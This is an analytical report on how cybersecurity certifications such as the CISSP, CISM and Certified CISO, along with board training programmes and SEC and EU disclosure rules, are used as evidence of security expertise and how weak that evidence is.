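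The lack of any published study of predictive validity is a bigger gap. ISC2's bulletins for 2024 and 2025 and its pages on the exam outline and adaptive testing explain in some detail how it writes and scores the exam, but they don't compare exam results with how holders later did at work. ISC2 may have done such research privately. For now, employers have to take the link between the exam and the job on trust or look for evidence from someone else.

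### Endorsement and the ethics code

To become a CISSP after passing the exam, Anna must complete an application within nine months. The application needs an endorser who holds an ISC2 certification and is in good standing. The endorser attests that, to the best of their knowledge, Anna has described her experience truthfully and is in good standing in the industry.

The endorser vouches for the application by name and would risk their own certification by lying for a friend. They confirm that Anna did the work, but ISC2 doesn't require them to judge how well she did it or to have ever supervised her.

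If Anna knows nobody suitable, ISC2 can endorse her itself, but she then has to supply proof of employment. That proof could well be better evidence that she held the job than a colleague's word. ISC2 also audits a random selection of applications and asks those candidates for more information, but the bulletin does not give the share of applications audited or how many applicants fail the check.

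She then answers questions about her legal background and agrees to the code of ethics. The code's four canons require members to protect society, act honourably and legally, serve those they work for competently, and advance and protect the profession. Members must also report breaches they see other members commit, and failing to report one may itself be a breach.

Promising to follow ISC2's code of ethics is easy, so the code's value depends on enforcement. A panel of peers can recommend action against a member who broke the code knowingly or intentionally, and ISC2 may then revoke the certification. This covers a security manager who lies about a breach. It gives much less protection against an honest, hard-working manager who is incompetent, even though the code also requires competent service.

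### Keeping the certification

The last step is to pay the first annual maintenance fee of $135. Open Exam Prep's *1.6 Pricing, AMF, CPE, and Maintenance Overview* (2026) gives the exam's standard price as $749 in the Americas and several other regions. With three annual fees, Anna will pay $1,154 over her first three years, not including study materials or retakes. That would be a small expense for many employers, but it is a lot for someone in a poorer country who pays for themselves.

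ISC2's *Certification Maintenance Handbook* also requires her to earn 120 continuing professional education credits every three years, at least 90 of them for activities related to the exam's domains. ISC2 suggests spreading the credits out but sets no annual minimum for full members, so Anna could leave nearly all of them to the final months. If she has earned the credits and paid her fees by the end of the cycle, her certification renews automatically.

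One credit takes about an hour of activity, so the requirement is roughly 40 hours a year. According to ANSI, webinars, training events and courses all qualify. Credits record only hours spent, so someone who answers email during a webinar earns as many as someone who learns a great deal from it. They therefore give an employer little idea of what the holder learned.

If Anna falls behind on credits or fees, ISC2 suspends her certification until she catches up. After two years of suspension, it terminates the certification. Under the May 2024 rules, people whose certification had been terminated had to pass the exam again to get it back. Under the 2025 bulletin, they can instead earn 120 credits within 12 months, including at least five in each domain and 40 in their main area of practice. Anna could therefore pass the exam once, let her certification lapse for years and regain it without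 another test.

ISC2 can also revoke certifications for cheating or for disclosing exam questions. Secrecy keeps the exam usable, but outsiders have to judge it from the outline and practice questions. None of these ways to lose a certification depends on how secure the holder's organisation is. That is reasonable, because a capable CISO can suffer a breach and a careless one can avoid one by luck. But it means that renewal does not remove poor performers, and a ten-year-old certification is mainly evidence that its holder once passed the exam and has kept up the payments and credits.

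### Three other designs

Other certifying bodies design their exams differently. ISACA's CISM tests knowledge of security management. Candidates may bring books and notes to GIAC exams. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam, from the training company OffSec, requires candidates to break into computers.

| Certification | What the candidate does | What a pass is evidence of | What it leaves untested |
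|---|---|---|---|
| CISM | Answers multiple-choice questions about managing security | Knowledge of how a security programme should work | Whether the holder can win a budget or lead people through a crisis |
| GIAC series | Answers questions on a fairly narrow subject with notes to hand; some exams add practical tasks on a computer | Ability to find and apply knowledge against the clock, plus some hands-on skill where there are practical tasks | Breadth, and in most of the series, management |
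| OSCP | Spends about a day attacking computers set up for the exam, then writes a report | Ability to find and exploit weaknesses | Defence, law, budgets and dealing with a board |

The CISM's subject matter is the closest of the three to a CISO's job, but the exam works much like the CISSP's. According to ISACA's *CISM Item Development Guide* (2017), the exam uses multiple-choice questions based on an analysis of what security managers do. ISACA, like ISC2, only lets people who already hold a certification write questions for its exam, according to *How do I write an exam question?*. Open Exam Prep's *Scaled Score and Preliminary Status* (2026) gives the pass mark as 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, with no separate pass mark for each domain, so a strong area can again make up for a weak one.

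ISACA's renewal rules are a little stricter. Open Exam Prep's *CPE Maintenance After Certification* puts the requirement at 120 hours over three years, with at least 20 in each year. ISACA's *Annual CPE Audit* describes a yearly check of randomly chosen holders. Those chosen to document their 2025 hours had until 7 August 2026 to do so or lose their certification. The audit deters people from inventing hours, but it can't show that the real ones were useful. Vendors' sales demonstrations will still earn credit until 2027, according to ISACA's *CPE Policy Changes for 2027*.

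GIAC's open-book format suits technical work, where people look things up all the time. Candidates can check a detail they have forgotten, but they will struggle to find answers quickly enough if they have never understood the subject. The format still rewards a well-organised index of notes, which is useful but an odd thing for a certification to test. Practical tasks bring the exam even closer to the job, because candidates have to get a result from a real tool.

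The OSCP goes furthest in testing practical skill. Candidates have to break into the machines, and they get no credit for naming the right technique if they can't make it work. For someone hiring a penetration tester, this is close to watching an applicant do the job for a day, although the examiners know that the exam machines have weaknesses candidates can find, and a real client's systems may not. The exam is also good evidence that a CISO candidate has this skill, but a CISO may seldom use it.

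ISC2 lets CISSP candidates replace a year of experience with a credential from its approved list, which includes the CISM, four GIAC certifications and Security+, whose candidates answer exam questions. The OSCP isn't on the list, even though its candidates spend a day breaking into computers. ISC2 doesn't explain individual decisions, but the OSCP may cover too little of two whole domains to reach the required 90% match, which is a reasonable rule for a broad certification.

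## What do programmes for security executives and directors assess?

A security manager who holds the CISSP or the CISM can go on to earn a credential designed for CISOs. Company directors can earn one in overseeing security without having worked in it. In some programmes, people can sit the exam without taking a course. More often, the provider teaches a course and tests people on it, and a few universities have set practical projects.

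### The Certified CISO exam

EC-Council, which also runs the Certified Ethical Hacker credential, offers the Certified CISO certification. According to its *C|CISO Candidate Handbook v6.1* (2025), candidates answer 150 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. The questions cover five domains: governance and audit, executive leadership, security controls and operations, core security knowledge, and planning and finance.

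Candidates who skip EC-Council's official course need five years of experience in each of the five domains. The years can overlap, and according to the application form, most senior security jobs involve all five domains at once. A doctorate in information security replaces three of the five years in four domains, and an MBA does the same in the finance domain, so someone with both could qualify after two years in a suitable post. EC-Council sells the official course and accepts it in place of experience in two domains.

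Applicants name people who can vouch for their work in each domain, such as a supervisor, client or colleague, and EC-Council contacts them. EC-Council's limits on retaking the exam are looser than ISC2's. Candidates who fail can retake it at once, but must wait 14 days after each further failure. They can make at most five attempts in 12 months, including the first.

The exam allows an average of one minute per question, which leaves little time for a complicated case with several defensible answers. An older outline on the US Defense Department's credentials site, DoD COOL's *Certified Chief Information Security Officer (CCISO)*, gave the largest weight, 25%, to core subjects such as firewalls, encryption and forensics, and 17% to strategic planning and finance. It also listed leadership tasks, such as negotiating with vendors and resolving problems within a team, but a multiple-choice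 exam can test only what candidates know about these tasks.

The course resembles the job more than the exam does. Students respond to scenarios that CISOs wrote, according to a flyer from BSI, which offers the training. But only the exam determines who passes. Attendees can also get a certificate of attendance by filling in an evaluation form, so an employer should check which document an applicant has.

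PECB's *Chief Information Security Officer* certification, a competitor to EC-Council's, requires an exam, five years of work of any kind, at least two years in security and 300 hours of project experience. Someone could meet those conditions without having led a security team.

### University certificates

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches CISO-Executive Education and Certification Program* (2012) describes a programme for CISOs with 12 full-day classes, each on a particular business case, over four months. Students would also design and carry out a project in a real organisation. SecurityWeek's *Carnegie Mellon Launches CISO Education Certification Program* adds that they had to present a project plan during three final days in Pittsburgh.

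An assessor could learn more from a project at work than from an exam, because the student has to win colleagues' cooperation and deal with whatever goes wrong. The results are harder to compare, though. A project at a well-run company may succeed whatever the student does, and a good student may fail because a manager cuts the budget.

New York University's certificate took nine months. Participants completed quizzes and exercises, such as drafting a CISO's job description, designing a risk committee and writing a privacy policy, and finished with a practical playbook. NYU was no longer actively awarding the certificate by November 2024.

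Other universities still run courses. UNLV's *Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) Professional Certificate* is a 14-week, partly online course that carries no academic credit. UNLV calls it both a "professional certificate" and an "executive certification course", so employers can't tell from the name alone what kind of credential it is. At Duke University, staff from law, public policy, engineering and computer science help to run the *CISO Executive Certificate Program*. That mix suits the CISO's job, but employers would still need to know how Duke assesses what participants have learned.

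### Courses for directors

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, sells a self-paced online course in overseeing security. The CERT Division, a security group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, issues the certificate. According to NACD's *CERT Certificate in Cyber-Risk Oversight Program*, the course takes about 16 hours, plus up to six for extra reading and exams. Participants go through a simulated crisis and must score at least 80% on the exam at the end of each module.

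The certificate never expires, so a director who earned it in 2017 can still list it, even though NACD updated the course in 2022 to keep up with changing threats. NACD also suggests that directors of public companies mention it in proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

Diligent Institute's *Cyber Risk & Strategy Certification* is similar. It takes about 15 hours and includes a simulated exercise, quizzes and an exam.

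Digital Directors Network, another membership organisation, mainly teaches technology executives who want to advise or join boards. Its course, *QTE 501 Boardroom Readiness Masterclass for Tech Executives*, leads to the *Boardroom Certified Qualified Technology Expert (QTE)* credential. Members take 13 hours of live classes and must score at least 70% on an exam. The classes teach the network's own framework for overseeing digital risk, so the exam probably tests knowledge of it. Holders must complete ten hours of further training every two years.

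Under the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's definitions, the QTE is closer to a certificate programme with a test at the end than to a certification, because people can earn it only by taking the network's own course. The network calls it a certification, and it has a renewal rule like a certification's.

Candidates can sit the exam for NACD's general director certification without taking the foundation course, but they must already serve on a board, which can be a non-profit's. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and 16 case studies, each with three or four steps. Candidates get two and a half hours for the case studies, or about nine minutes each, so these can test judgement in more depth than the Certified CISO's questions. But the exam covers all of a director's work, and risk oversight has a weight of only 20%. Security is just one of the risks that directors oversee.

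The table compares the programmes. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Programme | Entry requirement | Hours or length | Content | Assessment | Renewal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Council, Certified CISO | Five years in each of five domains, or in three with the course; degrees can replace some years | 2.5-hour exam; optional course | Governance, leadership, operations, core security, finance | 150 multiple-choice questions | 120 credits every three years; $100 a year | $1,099 without the course |
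| PECB, CISO | Five years' work, two years in security, 300 project hours | — | Leading a security programme | Exam | — | — |
| Carnegie Mellon University, as launched in 2012 | — | 12 days of classes over four months, plus a project | Business cases in security | Workplace project and presentation | — | — |
| NYU, no longer awarded | — | Nine months | Strategy, teams, risk, law | Quizzes, exercises and a playbook | — | — |
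| UNLV | — | 14 weeks | Strategy, finance, operations | — | — | — |
| Duke University | — | — | Oversight and leadership of security | — | — | — |
| NACD, CERT certificate | Aimed at directors and executives who report to boards | About 16 hours, plus up to six | Board oversight, security operations, new technology | Exam in each module, pass at 80% | None | $3,995 for members, $4,495 for others |
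| Diligent Institute | Aimed at directors and managers | About 15 hours | Cyber risk and talking with management | Quizzes and an exam | — | — |
| Digital Directors Network, QTE | Membership; aimed at technology executives | 13 hours | Corporate governance and digital risk | Exam, pass at 70% | Ten hours every two years | — |
| NACD, general director certification | Serving director and NACD member | 3.5-hour exam; optional course | Strategy, management's performance, risk | 50 multiple-choice questions and 16 case studies | 32 credits and $195 every two years | $3,995, course included |

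The two certifying bodies' exams and NACD's general certification provide some evidence of what candidates already knew. The exams for NACD's CERT certificate, Diligent's certification and the QTE show that people learned material from a course they had just taken. EC-Council's certificate of attendance requires no exam.

### The leadership that nobody tests

None of the assessments these providers describe tests whether a candidate can persuade, lead or challenge real people under pressure. A CISO may have to persuade a sceptical finance chief to pay for a dull but necessary upgrade, or keep a tired team working through an intrusion. A director has to keep pressing when the CISO gives a vague answer, even if the rest of the board wants to move on.

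NACD's crisis simulation is fairly close to the work directors do, but the certificate depends on finishing the course and passing the exams, not on how well someone handled the simulated crisis. For executives, Carnegie Mellon's workplace project probably came closest to the job, because students needed other people's help to finish it.

The gap exists for practical reasons. A provider would have to pay trained observers to watch each candidate for hours, and experienced CISOs might disagree about who had done well. A multiple-choice exam is much cheaper and gives every candidate the same questions.

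A professional association could make this sort of judgement, because its members know the work. The Professional Association of CISOs offers its members a code of conduct, mentoring, liability insurance and a "path to CISO Accreditation". It uses "accreditation" to mean approving individuals, which is usually called certification. The association does not explain in its public description how it would assess a CISO, and there is no clear evidence that it has accredited anyone yet. In 2026 EC-Council launched a Global CISO Council and claimed that no global professional body exclusively for CISOs had existed before, so the occupation does not yet seem to have one body that everybody recognises.

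### The Hall of Fame survey

EC-Council has published more than the other providers about how its credential holders fare. For its *Certified CISO Hall of Fame 2025 Report*, it surveyed Certified CISOs, received 346 usable responses from more than 87 countries, and chose its honourees from among the respondents. There were 50 honourees, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *CISOs shift from tech to boardroom risk, EC-Council says*.

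The respondents were enthusiastic. All of them said that future security leaders should pursue the credential, 98% said it had improved their leadership skills, and 97% said it had helped them communicate with top executives or the board. Three in four said it had helped them earn a promotion. Respondents also listed areas where they had contributed to their organisations since earning the credential:

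| Reported improvement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stronger alignment between IT and the business | 80% |
| More board engagement with security | 78% |
| Better compliance | 74% |
| More mature security practices | 65% |
| Fewer security incidents or less downtime | 46% |

Employers would probably care most about having fewer incidents, the result that the fewest respondents (46%) reported. Security did not necessarily get worse at the other organisations. The credential may also not have caused the reduction at the 46%, which may have bought better tools, hired more staff or had fewer incidents by chance.

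All of these answers are the holders' own accounts. EC-Council calls the alignment of security with business goals a "measurable outcome", but it relies on respondents to report it. One honouree reports a 40% fall in audit findings after he introduced a new security framework across his company. Even if an auditor confirmed that number, the framework could have produced the improvement without the credential.

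The respondents also had reasons to be generous. EC-Council was choosing award winners from among them, and applicants for the credential sign a declaration that they will not make "any derogatory remarks" about EC-Council or its certifications. Perhaps few holders remember signing it, but it is odd for EC-Council to require this promise and later ask the same people for their honest opinion.

EC-Council chose the honourees partly for their career progress after certification. Their careers therefore can't be evidence that the credential helps, because EC-Council would have found 50 successful people to honour even if the credential had no effect.

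The percentages come from all 346 respondents, which avoids that problem, but they may still be too high. EC-Council does not say how many holders it invited, and successful people may have been more likely to reply. Suppose it invited 1,000 holders, half of whom would credit the credential with a promotion. If 260 of that half replied and only 86 of the other half did, 75% of the 346 respondents would credit the credential with a promotion, compared with 50% of everyone invited.

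Even if every holder had replied, the survey could not show whether the credential helped people get promoted, because it includes nobody without it. Experienced security managers are often promoted anyway. If three in four similar managers without the credential were also promoted over the same period, the credential would have made no difference, but if only half were, it might have raised the share by 25 percentage points. EC-Council could begin to test this by comparing holders with applicants who met the experience requirement but failed the exam, although the two groups might differ in other ways too.

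EC-Council concedes that its findings may not represent security leaders in general, yet it also writes that the data "tells a definitive story". An older EC-Council page for employers goes further, saying that Certified CISOs will protect them from "unwanted and costly security breaches". However, applicants sign a declaration agreeing that EC-Council is not responsible for a holder's lack of knowledge or quality of work. Such disclaimers are ordinary legal caution, but this one is more realistic than the claim about breaches.

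NACD relies more on uptake, which measures sales rather than how well directors oversee security. In August 2026 it said that more than 700 directors and executives had earned the CERT certificate. NACD's *The CERT Certificate in Cyber-Risk Oversight Program Adds Emerging Technologies* (2022) gave the same figure four years earlier, so either few people have finished the course since then or NACD has not updated the number.

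### Few CISOs have taken board programmes

Few CISOs had completed a board certification programme by 2023. IANS Research's *CISOs as Board Directors* (2023) looked at 330 CISOs from the Russell 1000, an index of the largest American public companies, and found that only 2% of them, or about seven people, had done so. The researchers relied heavily on LinkedIn profiles and published biographies, and many profiles were outdated or hidden, so they may have missed some certificates, though the true figure would still be only 4% if they had missed half.

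Among CISOs who sat on company boards, 10% had a board certification. The study does not give the size of this group, but the percentages it reports would all fit a group of 21, in which case 10% is two people. These CISOs may also have earned the certification after they joined a board. NACD admits only serving directors to its general certification, and the study suggests that companies enrol new directors in such programmes.

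The study also scored CISOs on five traits: long experience in security, work outside it, a senior post at a large global company, an advanced degree, and being a woman or from an under-represented group. It classed the 14% who had at least four traits as ideal board candidates. CISOs on boards differed most from the main sample in work outside security, which 71% of them had done, compared with 32% of the main sample. The researchers chose the traits by looking at CISOs who already had board seats and consulting two experts from the firms behind the study. The traits may therefore help predict who gets appointed, but the study did not examine how well anyone performed as a director.

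All three firms behind the study stand to gain if companies decide that they need directors who understand security. IANS sells research and advice to security executives, Artico Search recruits them, and the CAP Group advises boards on cyber risk. Their advice that companies treat a board certification as a "nice-to-have" is less obviously in their interest.

They put more weight on soft skills such as persuasion and active listening, which they said companies assess in interviews. CISOs may have a lot to improve here. In a 2023 survey by IANS and Artico, only 34% of them had a solid understanding of individual executives' challenges and priorities. Steve Martano, a recruiter at Artico, said there was no consensus on which board programmes were most effective. He advised CISOs to choose well-established brands and ask directors they knew which programmes were worth taking.

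## How do regulators and companies use credentials as evidence of expertise?

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required American public companies to tell investors who manages their cybersecurity and what expertise those people have. The SEC had proposed asking about directors' expertise too, but dropped the idea. A company can cite a manager's certification as expertise, but the manager doesn't need one. By contrast, the Defense Department's directive 8570 required staff in security posts to get certified.

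### The proposal to name expert directors

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a disclosure rule, Item 407(j), that would have required a company with a cybersecurity expert on its board to name that director and describe the expertise, both in its annual report and in the proxy statement sent before shareholders voted on directors.

The SEC's proposal, reprinted in Digital Directors Network's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), did not define expertise but listed criteria for companies to consider: work experience, for example as a security officer, auditor or business continuity planner; a certification or degree in cybersecurity; and any other relevant knowledge, skills or background. A former CISO and a director who had recently passed an exam could therefore both have been presented as experts, and shareholders would have had to judge the difference from the companies' descriptions.

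People were already counting experts in incompatible ways. In *Boardrooms and Breaches*, a master's thesis he sent to the SEC, Nicolai (2023) contrasts two estimates. The CAP Group's analysis of companies in the Russell 3000 share index concluded that 90% of boards were not ready for the rules. A survey by the Wall Street Journal and NACD found that more than 75% of the organisations it covered already had at least one cyber expert on the board. The CAP Group and NACD both sell services to boards, so neither is a disinterested source, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each study counted as an expert.

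### Who wanted the rule and who opposed it

In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance sorted 191 comment letters on the SEC's proposals. Of the 83 that discussed the disclosure of directors' expertise, 27 were in favour, 48 were against and eight took another position. These counts cover only those who chose to write, so they don't measure the views of investors or companies in general.

Large investors were among the supporters. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote that the information would help shareholders vote on directors. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, wanted directors who could understand and question the risks a company faced. Seven US senators favoured a stronger rule that would require a company without an expert director to explain why.

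Several supporters also sold credentials or training. ISC2 (then written (ISC)²) said in its *Request for Comment* that not every director needed to be a security professional, but that a director given responsibility for information security should hold a certification accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, such as its own CISSP. SANS Institute (2022) offered to help the SEC with the rule and described itself as the largest provider of degrees and certifications in the field. In a passage that Lowry and colleagues quote, SANS compared certifying directors to the qualification that public accountants earn.

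NACD (2022), which sells courses in overseeing cyber risk, wanted "expertise" to include that kind of education. It said that few directors had worked in security but many had sought out such courses. Under NACD's wording, companies could have listed as experts both a director who had taken a short course and one who had spent a career in security. NACD also opposed requiring companies to disclose that they had no expert, arguing that attackers might take this as a sign of weakness.

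The supporters' interest in the rule does not make them wrong, and many opponents had an interest too, since companies would have paid for complying with the rule and for any hiring it prompted. Opponents included companies, trade associations, law and accounting firms, and the New York Stock Exchange. Many of them told the SEC that cybersecurity was not fundamentally different from other risks that directors oversee without specialist knowledge. A board has too few seats to give one to an expert in each major risk.

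Opponents also expected the disclosure rule to push companies to recruit experts, because shareholders might read a company's silence as carelessness. NACD similarly observed that whatever enters this part of the SEC's rules "often becomes the operating standard for boards".

The New York Stock Exchange doubted that there were enough cybersecurity experts to serve as directors. It noted that 7,848 companies had filed on the SEC's domestic forms in 2020, and feared that smaller companies would lose out to larger ones. The severity of the shortage depends on who counts as an expert. ISC2 had more than 170,000 members worldwide at the time, over twenty for each of those companies, so a rule that accepted any certification would nominally have left enough candidates. But the exchange meant people who also had the wider experience to be good directors, and there were certainly far fewer of them.

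Other objections concerned side effects. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the cost of certifications and degrees could hold back people from under-represented groups. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thought companies might spend money on an expert director instead of on defences. Some feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the directors whom companies named as experts.

Critics suggested that companies could instead disclose which outside experts the board consulted, how often it met the CISO or what training directors had taken. Disclosing training would still have rewarded certificates. The frequency of meetings with the CISO is a better indicator of oversight, although a board can meet its CISO every month without asking useful questions.

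### What the 2023 rule asks instead

The SEC adopted its final rule in July 2023 without the proposed Item 407(j), which would have required companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. It accepted that managers mostly design and run security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee them effectively, though it gave no figures for how often. It also expected companies that considered an expert director essential to disclose this without being required to.

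The rule on managers, Item 106, was kept, and it requires a company to describe management's role in handling material cybersecurity risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The company should say which managers or committees are responsible and describe their expertise fully. According to *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, this expertise may include work experience, "any relevant degrees or certifications", and other knowledge or skills. The company must also describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risks and learns about them, but it does not have to describe what board members know.

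Certifications are better suited to questions about managers, because the CISSP and the CISM cover work that managers do or supervise. But the SEC requires companies to describe managers' expertise without disclosing most of what an investor would need to check whether that expertise improves security. It did not require companies to publish measurements of their security, because no commenter had identified one suitable for every company. It also declined to require disclosure of independent assessments and audits.

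### The petition to bring directors back

On 2 July 2025, Digital Directors Network petitioned the SEC to restore Item 407(j) as first proposed. Nine other organisations joined the petition, including the security company Tenable, the investment firm Allegis Cyber Capital and the Information Systems Security Association, which represents practitioners. Valmiki Mukherjee signed for both the Cyber Future Foundation and the Professional Association of CISOs.

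Digital Directors Network sells the QTE credential and, according to an endnote in the petition, has been "recruiting, developing and certifying" executives and directors since 2019. If companies had to name their expert directors, more companies would want such directors, and more executives would want a credential to show them. Some of the other signatories sell security products or invest in companies that do, and an expert director might be more willing to approve spending on those products.

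The petition describes the proposal as a light disclosure rule that leaves the choice to companies. It also says that most companies were expected to respond by adding an expert, which the petitioners would "celebrate". They therefore agree with their opponents about the rule's likely effect but disagree about whether it would be good. As a precedent, they cite a similar disclosure rule for financial experts that resulted from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The petition credits that rule with bringing financial expertise onto boards.

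The comparison has some merit, but the SEC has long defined a financial expert, and Nicolai bases his definition of a security expert on that one. The petition asks the SEC to bring back a rule that does not define a security expert. Under a vague rule, companies could fill their boards with people they call experts without making the boards much better at overseeing security.

According to the petition, evidence has "repeatedly proven" that expert directors strengthen security. Its main support for this claim is interview research by Lowry and colleagues on how directors, executives and consultants see board oversight. These people can judge whether a director asks good questions, but their opinions can't show that companies with expert directors suffer less harm from attacks.

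The petition also describes its opponents unfairly. It says they lacked deep knowledge of security and counts hackers among them, but the SEC lists Microsoft among those who argued that directors could oversee cybersecurity risk without specialist expertise. The petition also lists the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) as a supporter, while the SEC cites the AICPA's letter for the opposing argument.

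It is unclear whether the SEC has answered the petitioners. In June 2026, nearly a year after they wrote, Item 106 still called for companies to disclose the expertise of managers but not of directors, according to the eCFR.

### What companies wrote

The first annual reports under the new rule mentioned certifications far more often than earlier reports did. In *SEC cyber disclosure*, Lines (2024) counted five mentions of the CISSP in annual reports from the first half of 2023 and 350 in the first half of 2024. He welcomed the increase and called the CISSP a good indicator of expertise. ITPro's *SEC cyber security filings on the rise as new reporting rules bite* (2024) suggested that the increase could be a sign of growing expertise.

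The figure counts mentions of the CISSP, and a single filing can contain several, so the 350 mentions came from at most 350 companies, or about 6% of the roughly 6,000 public companies that Lines refers to. His employer, Panaseer, uses the article to promote its software for monitoring security controls, though that gives it no obvious reason to inflate this number.

A 70-fold rise in a year also can't reflect a similar rise in the number of certified managers, because the number of CISSP holders worldwide grew by only about 16% between March 2024 and December 2025. Companies had a new section to fill, and the rule's instructions suggested including certifications. Mentions of a widely used security framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology rose 22-fold over the same period, from 51 to 1,141.

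Large companies seem to rely less on credentials. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues for the law firm Gibson Dunn, examined 97 annual reports from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Of these reports, 88% described the experience or qualifications of the managers responsible for security. Companies cited past jobs and years of experience more often than education or certifications. When they specified the number of years, it ranged from 15 to more than 30.

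This makes sense for companies that can hire someone who has already run security at another large organisation. A certification that requires about five years of work experience adds little to that record. Smaller companies may have less experienced managers and rely more on certifications, but the survey did not cover them.

In the same survey, 14% of companies reported having directors with information security experience, although the SEC had dropped the requirement to do so, Item 407(j). Handler and colleagues suggest that the companies may have been responding to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which scores companies on their governance and asks how many of their directors have information security skills.

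The SEC's staff read these sections, and by the end of November 2024 they had sent five letters about them, none to the companies in the survey. In one, they asked Wilhelmina International, a modelling agency, to discuss the relevant expertise of the senior leaders who managed its cyber risk, and the company agreed to do so in future. The staff can insist on a fuller description, but the rule sets no standard for whether the expertise is good enough.

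### Why credentials can multiply on paper

A disclosure rule changes what companies write before it changes whom they employ. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 400 have a security chief with the CISSP. Five of those 400 mention the certification in the year before the rule, and 350 mention it in the year after. Mentions rise 70-fold even though the same people are running security with the same knowledge as before.

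Certifications suit company filings because they are brief to state, outsiders can check them, and they stay true after a breach. A claim that the CISO is good at persuading colleagues or spotting trouble early is harder to prove and could look foolish a year later. Lawyers who review a filing will probably prefer the certification, even if the company hired the CISO for those other qualities.

In time, companies may also get their current managers certified. Suppose 100 of the 600 companies without a certified security chief pay for theirs to take the CISSP exam. The exam and the first annual fee cost $884 per person, far less than replacing a weak manager. The share of certified security chiefs rises from 40% to 50%, but unless the new holders learned something useful while studying, they are no better at their jobs than before.

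If two companies' filings both mention the CISSP, investors can't use it to judge which company's manager is better. A filing that omits it is also hard to interpret, because the manager may lack the certification or may have a career that makes it seem unnecessary.

Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, measured how much a rule changed what companies wrote in their annual reports, using a sample of 61 American public companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. In the reports for 2023, the median number of statements about cybersecurity was 24 without the new section and 44 with it. Including the section raised the median number of statements about how the company reduces its risk from one to 19.

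The attacks had a much smaller effect. The median company made one statement about reducing risk in the year before it was attacked, and three years after the attack it still made only two. These companies may well have improved their defences without writing about it. If so, annual reports are a poor guide to changes in security, since companies can also write more about security without doing more.

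Adams and Moore did not analyse the content of the new sections, but they review research on earlier filings. Some studies found that companies repeated generic text their lawyers had approved, and that disclosures became less closely related to later incidents after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Others found that disclosures still reflected companies' awareness of security or gave investors useful information.

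Disclosure could still lead companies to hire more competent security chiefs. A board that has to describe an underqualified chief in public may decide to replace them, and investors may question the board's choice. A researcher could test this by comparing the security chiefs whom public companies appointed before and after the rule with those appointed at similar private companies, which the rule does not cover. The comparison would need to use the appointees' past achievements rather than their certifications, because companies have the most reason to display certifications.

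### Rules that ask for understanding or training

Some regulators require boards to understand cybersecurity but do not require a credential. New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Section 500.4 of its cybersecurity regulation, amended in 2023, requires the board to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and allows it to use advisers. The company's CISO must be qualified, but the regulation does not name a certification that would be sufficient.

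The European Union relies more on training. Article 20 of NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires a company's management body to approve its security measures and oversee their implementation. Members of that body can be liable for failures. They must also take training that gives them enough knowledge and skill to identify risks and assess how the company manages them.

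The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to EU financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for risks from information technology. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training that matches the risks their company faces.

| Rule | Who needs the expertise | What the rule requires | Role of a certification |
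|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 407(j), dropped in 2023 | No one, but companies would name expert directors | A description of their expertise | One of the listed criteria |
| SEC, Item 106 | No one, but companies describe responsible managers | A description of their expertise | One of the listed examples |
| New York, section 500.4 | The board as a whole | Enough understanding to oversee security, with advisers if needed | None |
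| NIS2, Article 20 | Every member of the management body | Training that gives sufficient knowledge and skills | None |
| DORA, Article 5 | Every member of the management body | Up-to-date knowledge, with regular training | None |

New York's requirement comes closest to what a regulator presumably wants, a board that can tell when management's account of security doesn't make sense. It is also the hardest to check. An examiner could interview directors, or read the minutes to see whether they questioned a report and what happened next. Either takes time and judgement, and a company can't be sure in advance that it will pass.

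Training is easier to verify than knowledge, because a company can keep each director's certificate of completion and produce it when a supervisor asks. But the purpose of training under NIS2 and DORA is to gain knowledge, and a director can complete a course without learning anything. If supervisors check only the certificates, the European rules will have the same weakness as a disclosure rule that rewards credentials.

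The European rules spread the duty across the whole management body. When a company names one expert director, the others may be tempted to leave security to that person. Training everyone makes this harder to justify, though it probably gives each of them only basic knowledge.

Article 20 of NIS2 does not state that boards need an expert director, although Digital Directors Network argues that they need one to meet the directive's requirements. A director with no background in security could learn enough to assess a company's risk management without becoming an expert. A 2024 European Central Bank policy is a closer precedent for the petition, which describes the policy as requiring bank boards to include directors with cybersecurity expertise.

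Directors can be liable under NIS2, which gives them a personal reason to take their training seriously. It also gives them a reason to collect certificates, which they can show the authorities if they are accused of neglect.

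## Do the exams reward memorised frameworks over skill?

In 2010 a cybersecurity commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, criticised the certifications that American employers were using to choose security staff. According to its report, *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, by Karen Evans and Franklin Reeder, the certification regime was "not merely inadequate" but created "a dangerously false sense of security".

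### What the commission objected to

The commission gave two reasons. People and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably improve anyone's ability to handle security risks. The credentials also mostly showed that holders could document compliance with policies and laws, while the country needed people who could prevent attacks or respond to them.

Neither reason concerns memorisation, since an exam on compliance or hacking could test either judgement or recall. Reeder came closer to that complaint in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014), writing that early credentials rested on "knowledge testing and unmonitored experience". He wanted supervised practice, as in medicine. The National Academies' definition of a professional, taken from his remarks at a workshop, includes a sustained period of mentored experience. The CISSP requires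 years of work, but nobody has to have supervised or judged it.

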